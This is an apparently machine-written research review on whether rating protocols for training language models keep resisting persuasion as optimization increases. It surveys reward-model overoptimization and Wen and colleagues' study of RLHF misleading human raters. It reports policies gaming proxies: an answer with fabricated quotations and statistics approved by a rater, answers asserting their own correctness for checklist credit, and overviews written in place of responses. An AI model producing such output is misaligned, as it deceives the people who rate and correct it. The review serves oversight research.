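# Testing whether rating protocols still resist persuasion as models are optimized harder

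## What is being tested: rating protocols under optimization

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on ratings. People or another language model rate sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. The method depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. But raters also respond to presentation, and a longer, tidier or more confident answer often scores higher whether or not it is correct. Training on such ratings can therefore make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

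Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the rating protocol, which is the procedure for judging answers, including what the rater sees, what question the rater answers, and how much time and help the rater gets. A neutralizing protocol is meant to keep presentation (length, format, tone, confidence) from influencing judgments of content. Some of these protocols reduce bias on the answers researchers have tried them on, but finding out whether they still work after a model has trained against them takes a different kind of experiment.

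### One wrong answer, written twice

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge a language model's answers to reading questions. One question was whether redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, would (A) improve the publications overall or (B) bring publishers more money. The right answer is A.

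Before training on ratings, the model answered B. Its argument was that open access frees publishers from charging readers, so they can spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. The flaw in this argument is easy to spot because nobody has paid that money. After training, the model answered B again, but its answer opened with apparent quotations from the passage about a 2006 economic study, a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, and $16 billion for the American one. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. Even at face value, the figures describe national economies, not publishers' income. The human rater, who had three minutes and access to the passage, approved the answer with the comment "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

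If ratings like that one are used in training, the training signal includes the high score for the version with quotations and figures, but not the fact that the answer was wrong. Training then makes quotations and figures more frequent in right and wrong answers alike, even if nobody intends it.

### From ratings to a trained policy

Training produces far more answers than people could rate at a reasonable cost, so developers collect a limited set of ratings and fit a reward model to them, which predicts the score a rater would give. They then optimize the policy (the model whose answers get rated) against the predicted score. The score used in optimization is called the proxy reward because it stands in for true quality. It can come from a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a set of ratings directly. If raters credit statistics without checking them, a reward model fitted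 to their ratings will tend to give higher scores to answers that include statistics, whether or not they are accurate.

An experiment needs a gold label, a verdict treated as truth, to check whether the proxy still tracks quality. The label may come from an exact match with a known answer, a full test suite for a program, experts judging without a time limit, or a stronger model. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers, as judged by the gold label, that the rater approves. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls.

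One of the two common ways to optimize is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers to a question and the experimenter keeps the one that the rater or reward model scores highest. The policy itself does not change, but selection can bring out rare failures. If a policy writes a certain kind of convincing wrong answer 2% of the time, and the reward model ranks this kind above everything else the policy writes, then the wrong answer is selected 2% of the time with n = 1, about 28% with n = 16, and about 87% with n = 100. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model placed a long, step-by-step but wrong solution to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it scored.

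In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Repeating this cycle, perhaps hundreds of times, can lead the policy to write answers it would almost never have written at the start.

Success under best-of-n does not guarantee success under reinforcement learning, or the reverse. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, and notes that ranking accuracy can play a different role in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models scored well on its fixed benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged when they supplied the reward for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. These models had a different starting point from the policy or had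 trained on unfamiliar prompts.

Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training has pushed a policy towards a high rating. Experimenters measure it by the n in best-of-n sampling, by the number of training steps, or by KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. KL divergence is expressed here in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. For best-of-n, a simple formula gives the KL divergence from n alone.

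### The main kinds of neutralizing protocol

Ratings of answers as the model wrote them are raw feedback, and ratings that come from a neutralizing protocol are neutralized feedback. Five kinds of protocol recur in the literature:

- Rewriting in a uniform style: a language model or an editor puts every answer into the same style before the rater sees it.
- Statistical correction: raters judge the answers as written, and a regression afterwards estimates how much length and format moved their votes and takes that part out.
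- Separate scores: raters give content and presentation a score each, so that a pleasant style has somewhere else to go.
- Claim-by-claim checklists: raters answer a series of narrow yes/no questions about an answer in place of one overall judgment.
- Rater training: raters practise on examples, learn what to look for, and drop out if their accuracy stays low.

Rewriting has been used before with human raters. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 experts reviewed research proposals by people and by a language model without knowing which was which. A model first rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the first author then checked every human proposal for lost content. In a small side study, experts who tried to tell the two sources apart were right 50% of the time, which is chance. This is good evidence that the style no longer revealed whether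 a person or a model wrote a proposal, but it doesn't show whether a bad idea can still convince raters.

Rewriting is also difficult because presentation and content are hard to separate. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives instructions for disguising the authorship of peer-review sentences, which ban emphatic adjectives and modal hedges and aim for 12 to 25 words a sentence. But a "probably" may express real doubt, and removing it makes the claim more certain than its writer made it. An editor told to preserve content would also keep the invented billions in the open-access example. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that restyling answers reduced but did not eliminate language-model judges' preference for their own writing. On the study's measure of that bias, one small model went from 8.4% to 5.9%.

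Statistical correction comes from public leaderboards where people vote between two models' answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang took the usual regression, which predicts votes from the difference between the two models' estimated strengths, and added terms for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. Length mattered most, and the correction lowered GPT-4o-mini's ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They warn that the data are observational, so a longer answer may also be a better one, for instance because it reasons step by step. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for loading time. These corrections cover only the features someone has thought to include. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone, and the ranking changed again; very positive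 answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Scoring each dimension separately seems to help model judges more than human raters. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) reports that it significantly improved language-model evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but brought no significant improvement with crowd workers. This may be because people's general impression of an answer's quality affects each separate score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers answered a yes/no question about factual errors, separately from any overall score, and still missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also marked answers as less factual when the answers belonged to a different question, although they were instructed to judge factuality in absolute terms.

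The evidence on checklists comes mostly from model judges. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) drew a checklist from each user instruction. A language model scored responses on each item, with help from small verification programs where possible, and a weighted average of the scores became the reward. The trained model improved on all five benchmarks in the study. But in initial experiments, optimizing for the checklist sometimes led models to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a catch-all item to stop this.

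Hosking and colleagues expect that precise instructions and a trained group of raters would partly help. The raters in the open-access example had already had similar preparation. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, had each judge ten practice arguments, and kept 35 after removing those with very low accuracy, especially any who agreed blindly with the model.

### Why a static test cannot establish durability

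A static test applies a rating protocol to a fixed set of answers that no one has optimized against that particular protocol. Answers from a policy trained on raw feedback may be very persuasive, but they are still a static test of a neutralizing protocol, because nothing has yet pushed the policy towards that protocol's own mistakes.

A static test estimates the false positive rate (FPR) over the wrong answers that some policy writes now. Suppose a checklist accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, for a static FPR of 1%. A policy trained against the checklist is rewarded for that one wrong answer and not for the other ninety-nine, so it learns to write more answers like it. Optimization in effect searches for the protocol's remaining weaknesses, so a low static FPR doesn't limit how high the FPR can rise during training.

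Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the errors of language model judges before and during optimization, using a panel of three stronger language models as the gold standard. Their rubrics are checklists with a weight on each item. On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited an item in 10.3% of its medical judgments and 19.8% of its science judgments. They then trained a policy against it. Among the items that GPT-4o-mini newly credited from one checkpoint to the next, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The finding is the rise itself, since these shares have a different denominator from the starting error rates and can't be compared with them directly. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had starting error rates of 4.8% in medicine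 and 5.5% in science, and its share of wrong new credits showed no upward trend.

The static test ranked these two judges correctly, but it could not show that only one judge's errors would grow during training. The kinds of error barely changed. At every stage, the judges gave credit when an item asked for two things and the answer contained only one, or when the answer gave a related concept instead of the right one. A careful static test might have found these weaknesses, but it would not have shown how often a trained policy would exploit them.

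Other cases involve behaviour that was rare or seemed harmless at first. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a GPT-4-based judge, initially left length and style uncorrected because people showed similar biases in the data its designers had analysed. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the problem with those biases became apparent only after the benchmark became a leaderboard. *OPD Before RL* (2026) documents answers that earn checklist credit from a model judge by asserting their own correctness. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the paper's checks flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers for regrading. The weakness need not involve presentation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained policies against model judges on school mathematics and found that the wrong answers that later passed were cleanly structured but had errors in the arithmetic. They were also shorter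 on average than before, so a static test for length bias would have missed them.

A test therefore has to measure how a protocol's FPR changes as optimization pressure grows. Durability is how little it rises. Residual persuasion is the rise that remains after the protocol has neutralized presentation, measured as the FPR on answers from a policy optimized against that protocol minus the FPR on the starting policy's answers. Suppose one protocol's FPR goes from 0.30 to 0.32 over training and another's goes from 0.15 to 0.45. A static test would rank the second higher, but its residual persuasion is 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the first, and by the end of training its FPR is also higher. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), again with model judges, gives another reason to measure change. A constant bias in a judge shifts its whole score curve by the same amount, so the bias can't create or hide a growing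 divergence from the gold judge.

### Why the gap and the FPR can disagree

Many experiments report a simpler quantity, the approval–accuracy gap: the share of answers the rater approves minus the share that are correct. Zhou writes out how it depends on the FPR. Let FNR be the share of correct answers that the rater rejects. The rater approves accuracy × (1 − FNR) of all answers rightly and (1 − accuracy) × FPR wrongly. Adding the two and subtracting accuracy gives

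gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR.

With FNR fixed at 0.10, three cases show what can happen.

| Accuracy | FPR | Share approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

From the first row to the second, wrong answers become more convincing and the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.18, as expected. In the third row, the policy is also more accurate, and the gap shrinks to 0.04. This is smaller than in the first row, even though the rater still approves 60% of wrong answers, up from 40% in that row. An experimenter looking only at the gap would conclude that the rating protocol had improved. The gap can even be zero while the rater approves many wrong answers, because wrongly rejected correct answers offset them (at accuracy 0.80, this happens with an FPR of 0.40).

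The FPR alone is misleading in a different way, because it doesn't show how many answers are wrong. An FPR of 0.60 means 12 wrongly approved answers in a thousand when accuracy is 0.98, but 480 when accuracy is 0.20. An experiment on durability therefore has to report both measures, along with accuracy, at every level of optimization pressure.

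## True quality as optimization increases: the reward-model experiments

Measuring accuracy and FPR at every level of optimization pressure takes many gold labels, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as true quality. Because the model could score any answer at almost no cost, they could track true quality throughout optimization. Later researchers have used the same design. Except where people are mentioned, every rater in the experiments below is a model.

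### A reward model in place of the raters

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The gold model played roughly the role that human raters play in training an ordinary reward model.

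They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, both by best-of-n (n up to 1,000, and later 60,000) and by PPO, and plotted the proxy score and the gold score against KL divergence. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Policies optimized against larger proxies reached higher gold scores, which then fell more slowly.

A riddle in the paper's appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what "true quality" means in this setup. With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the curves are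 smooth only when averaged over many questions. But here the gold model scored a grand description above the right answer, and that counts as an improvement in the curve.

Gao and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their work. They measure how far a proxy departs from its rater, and leave out how far the rater departs from what people actually want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do the job. Persuasion belongs to that omitted part. To test a rating protocol with their method, an experimenter has to move everything up one step: the ratings collected under the protocol become the proxy, and the gold label has to come from somewhere the policy's prose can't reach, such as a known answer. (Another model as gold judge is a risky substitute, since it can be fooled too.)

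### What best-of-n costs in nats

The horizontal axis of these plots is KL divergence. For best-of-n, nobody has to measure it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from u, the share of a policy's possible answers that have a lower proxy score than a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score below it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

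| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples as the last.

The derivation assumes that the n samples are all different answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound in general. Their example is a policy with two equally likely answers. Once selection always picks the better answer, the policy has moved log 2 = 0.69 nats and can't move any further, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps rising with n. The formula is close when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below one. Policies that write paragraph-long arguments usually meet this condition, but a policy that replies with a single letter or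 number doesn't.

Tied ratings cause the same problem in protocols that ask raters for a yes or a no, because best-of-n can then only discard the rejected answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the KL divergence for a policy that resamples until its answer falls in a chosen set as the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. For a rater who approves half of all answers, that is again 0.69 nats, however large n is. An experimenter who selects directly on approvals might find that the protocol's FPR hardly rises and call the protocol durable, even though it faced little optimization pressure. Selecting on a graded score avoids this, and a reward model fitted to the approvals can supply one.

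### Where the curves turn

Gao and colleagues fitted their gold scores with two formulas. Both use d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. Both forms were found by trial and error, but the best-of-n form, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then predicted the results out to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

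Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is labeled the maximum score in one of the paper's captions, but by the formula it is the position of the maximum.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and therefore four times its KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The height of the peak is β times this d, or β·e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), where d is e times its value at the peak and KL is about 7.4 times its value there.

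Two invented protocols under best-of-n illustrate the consequences for testing. Both have α = 1, but one has β = 0.25 and the other has β = 0.50.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

The protocols produce nearly the same true quality at n = 2, and a study with a few hundred gold labels might not detect the difference. At n = 148, true quality is at its highest under one protocol and has fallen back to where it started under the other.

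### What α and β would mean for a protocol

α is the rate at which early optimization buys true quality. If ratings depend partly on things unrelated to correctness, such as a pleasant tone or the rater's mood, some of the optimization goes into those things and α is lower. Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved noise of this kind dilutes the gain without ever reversing it, so noise alone can't explain a curve that turns down.

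They attribute the downturn, and so most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns this as a rule. Optimization then lengthens the policy's answers until the rule no longer holds.

A static test of a rating protocol on the starting policy's answers therefore gives some evidence about α but very little about β. Removing the effect of length from the ratings should raise α. Whether it also lowers β depends on whether the policy can find another feature that raters wrongly reward.

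β isn't a property of the ratings alone, however. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it fell smoothly as the proxy grew, with the same gold model supplying the labels throughout. So if an experimenter trains a large reward model on neutralized feedback and a small one on raw feedback, the difference in β may have nothing to do with the protocols. Both need reward models of the same size and type.

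The policy's size seems to matter less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. They warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can manipulate a proxy on purpose, which theirs were too weak to do. This warning applies more strongly to the models of 2026.

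R is also an average quality score, so it can improve while the FPR rises, as the approval–accuracy gap can. Fitting these forms to the gold score therefore doesn't replace plotting the FPR.

### The whole curve from one pool of answers

One pool of answers is enough to measure the gold score at n = 4, 16 and 64, without repeating a separate experiment many times for each n. OpenAI describes the method, and Gao and colleagues used it for all their best-of-n results.

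The experimenter samples N answers to a prompt, gets a gold label for each, and ranks them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best). Best-of-n selects the highest-ranked answer in a subset of n. The answer with rank i is the highest-ranked in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets, because the other n − 1 members must come from the i − 1 answers ranked below it. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The expected gold score of best-of-n is the average of the gold labels, each weighted by the fraction of subsets in which its answer ranks highest.

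With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six subsets. The worst answer wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three, so their weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Changing n changes the weights but requires no new answers or labels.

The same weights work for anything recorded about each answer. If an experimenter records whether each answer is wrong and whether a rater approved it, the weights give the expected share of selected answers that are wrong and the expected share that are both wrong and approved. Dividing the second by the first gives the FPR at that n. When n is close to N, nearly all the weight falls on a few top-ranked answers and the estimate for any one prompt becomes noisy, so the pool should be much larger than the largest n of interest, or there should be many prompts.

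### Equal KL is not equal pressure

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and also for the same amount of overoptimization. Best-of-n stays near the starting policy, whereas reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence doesn't affect the score, because a policy can drift into different wording that changes neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

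The same KL divergence can improve quality more under one optimization method than another, or as OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal". In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n can perform well at much lower KL. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web, did better with best-of-64 (3.17 nats by the formula) than with reinforcement learning, although OpenAI notes that 64 attempts also let the model visit many more websites.

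In Gao and colleagues' data, the two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between proxy and gold score and later peaked at a higher gold score. Plotting against proxy score is useful for comparing methods on a single proxy, but less useful for comparing two protocols, because a point on one protocol's scale may not equal a point on the other's. It is safer to run the same optimization method against both protocols and compare the results at equal KL.

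Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The run settled at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, so the penalty didn't make up for a bad proxy, though Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

The method also relies on recording KL properly during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against saved KL values for reward models that write their verdicts as text. According to the paper, the plots are not a fitted KL law, and how the KL values had been processed could not be fully reconstructed. Some of the values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be.

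### How the number of labels limits the gain

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with data size than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

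Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for data and optimization together. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theory treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as √(2 log m). Together the two limits give

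gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of this bound.

The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so adding data raises it slowly. Ignoring p, doubling the budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. A budget beyond log M adds no further gain and risks overoptimization. The law describes the best gain that the data could support, so it levels off where the curve for a particular proxy turns down.

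Aouad and colleagues took gold labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

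This is good evidence for slow growth in M and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each fit has only ten points. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fit about as well as the exact formula (0.990 against 0.992 under best-of-n), and with noisy labels it fit slightly better. The fits cover only how the peak depends on M, so the joint dependence on M and K still rests on the theory. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets were also more varied. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

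Even so, the result affects how two protocols should be compared. On the bare √log M form, a reward model trained on 30,000 labels has a ceiling about 13% higher than one trained on 3,000 equally good labels. Neutralized labels usually cost more, because someone has to rewrite the answers or work through a checklist, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. The neutralizing protocol could then do worse than raw feedback because it had less data, and appear to have failed to stop persuasion. Both protocols therefore need the same number of labels, preferably on the same prompts with the same number of comparisons per prompt. A company may also want to know which protocol does better for the same money, but that comparison mixes the protocol's durability with its price. If Gao and colleagues' threshold holds for other models, a study with a few hundred labels per protocol would compare two reward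 models that had both learned almost nothing.

### Failures that ordinary validation figures missed

Developers usually validate a reward model or a judge with a static test of how often it agrees with known preferences, or of how well its scores correlate with reference scores. Two studies from 2026 ran such a test alongside best-of-n selection, and the two methods led to different conclusions.

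Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on 160,800 human preferences between chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset, after reversing a chosen fraction of them. For the smaller of two model types, reversing 10, 20 and 30% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. The average margin between the preferred and the rejected answer shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller type and about 33% for the larger.

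Wu then had each reward model choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on unreversed labels served as the gold standard. With unreversed labels, selection raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were reversed and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Every reward model's own score kept rising as the number of answers grew, including that of the model trained with 50% of labels reversed.

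The result at 50% corruption is less alarming than Wu makes it sound, because accuracy also falls to chance there and any routine check would catch it. The results at 10 to 30% matter more, because selection gets worse while accuracy barely changes. The gold standard was trained on the same dataset, so errors in the original human labels don't count as errors in this experiment.

The reward models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed, and at 50% the rank correlation was 0.39. So a neutralizing protocol that hides presentation from raters but leaves them less certain, and their votes noisier, might produce a reward model with a stronger length bias. Nobody has tested this, but an experimenter could easily check for it.

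Which labels were wrong also mattered a great deal. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs closest in quality, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were reversed instead. Persuasive presentation presumably decides votes most often on close pairs. Random error does less damage. In one of Aouad and colleagues' conditions, noise flipped a third of the labels, again mostly on close pairs, and the √log M trend still held. Noise flips a close pair less than half the time, so it averages out with enough data, but a bias that always favours the wrong answer trains the reward model to favour it too.

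Wu's study also included an experiment with fifty online workers, who chose between pairs of answers. On some trials, the site then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many went on to justify the choice they hadn't made. People evidently hold such preferences weakly. But the swap came after the vote, so the study doesn't measure how many ordinary labels are wrong.

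In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge by having it score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But when it had to pick the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

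Both sets of scores varied mostly between prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, so a judge whose scores only follow prompt difficulty will correlate well with the reference without helping to choose among four answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also gave tied scores in about two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers, which left much of the choice to chance.

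The choice of test answers can hide these problems. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the set, the same judge's correlation rose to 0.82, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose to 67%. A validation set that pairs good answers with obviously poor ones would make almost any protocol look sound.

The study also shows the limits of correcting scores after the fact. Rescaling five judges' scores to better match the reference raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not change selection, because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order. Including answer length in the correction improved selection by 2.6 percentage points, but only by breaking ties, and it made the judges worse at identifying the better of two answers.

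Landesberg tested a single round of selection with a fixed judge, so the study has no curve and shows no overoptimization. The KL formula for best-of-n doesn't apply because the four answers came from several models and system prompts. The study does show that a protocol's ranking can depend on n, the number of answers to choose from. With two answers, GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared them side by side and 21% when it scored each alone. With four answers and every pair compared, side-by-side judging did worse than separate scoring. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% against 26% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 achieved 69% against 80% in a pilot with 40.

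## Human approval of wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning

The overoptimization curves above describe model raters, but the study behind the open-access example measured people. Wen and colleagues, who presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, hired raters to judge a policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning. Every answer had a gold label. The raters gave raw feedback, without a protocol meant to neutralize presentation, so the study provides a baseline for testing such protocols.

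### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, which is what developers want; the human reward, which is the verdict of one person with limited time; and the training reward, which is an automatic proxy for that verdict. The policy is trained only on the proxy, so to mislead people it has to learn behavior that exploits the proxy and also deceives human readers. In many known cases of overoptimization, the behavior exploits the proxy but doesn't deceive people. In one of their examples, a summarizer trained on an automatic score wrote barely readable summaries, which a human reader would reject at once.

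The reading task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had decided the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, which has algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it gave the expected output on every test.

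Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards for the reading task. They trained a task-specific reward model on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions, collected in an earlier study of AI debate, and a general reward model on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, there weren't enough human ratings to fit a reward model, so they first watched how their raters worked. The raters mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed its problem's two easiest tests, the two that most of the starting policy's programs could pass. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one human and another and higher than the 0.49 for full correctness.

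Both policies had 7 billion parameters, one built on Llama 2 and the other on DeepSeek-Coder. They were first trained to imitate human-written arguments or reference programs, and then trained with PPO.

The 35 reading raters came from the freelancing site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired twenty but dropped those who submitted ChatGPT-style evaluations or wrote careless tests. They sampled 250 questions per dataset. Reading raters had three minutes per question and access to the passage, which takes about 15 minutes to read in full. Programming raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. No rater knew which policy had written an answer or saw the same question twice. Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as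 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so 50% ("not sure") counted as rejection.

### Where the extra approvals went

| Task and training reward | FPR before | FPR after | Error rate before | Error rate after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
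| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The error rate is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that the rater misjudged. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings.

The changes in approval and the error rate together show whether people approved more wrong answers or more right ones. Approving one more wrong answer raises both figures, while approving one more right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. If accuracy stays fixed, half the sum of the two changes is the growth in wrong approvals, and half their difference is the growth in right ones. For programs, wrong approvals grew by 14 points (as a share of all programs) and right approvals didn't grow. Under the general reward, wrong approvals grew by 8 points and right approvals by 1. Under the task-specific reward, wrong approvals grew by 11 points and right approvals fell by 5.

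After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, raters misjudged its answers on the reading task more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. They did so even though they had the passage in front of them and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) defines human discrimination as the rate at which raters approve right answers minus the rate at which they approve wrong ones. With both rates, one can recover a model's true accuracy by subtracting the approval rate for wrong answers from the share of all answers approved, then dividing by discrimination. When accuracy is about one half, as it was on the reading task, discrimination is one minus twice the raters' error rate. On that task, it fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 under the general reward and from 0.14 to −0.17 under the task-specific one.

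Suppose a developer had measured the raters' error rates on the starting policy's answers and used them to correct the approvals of the policy trained on the general reward. Dividing the 9.4 extra points of approval by 0.18 would give an estimated accuracy gain of about 50 points, although accuracy had hardly moved. The correction method is sound, but the error rates came from a static test, and training had changed them.

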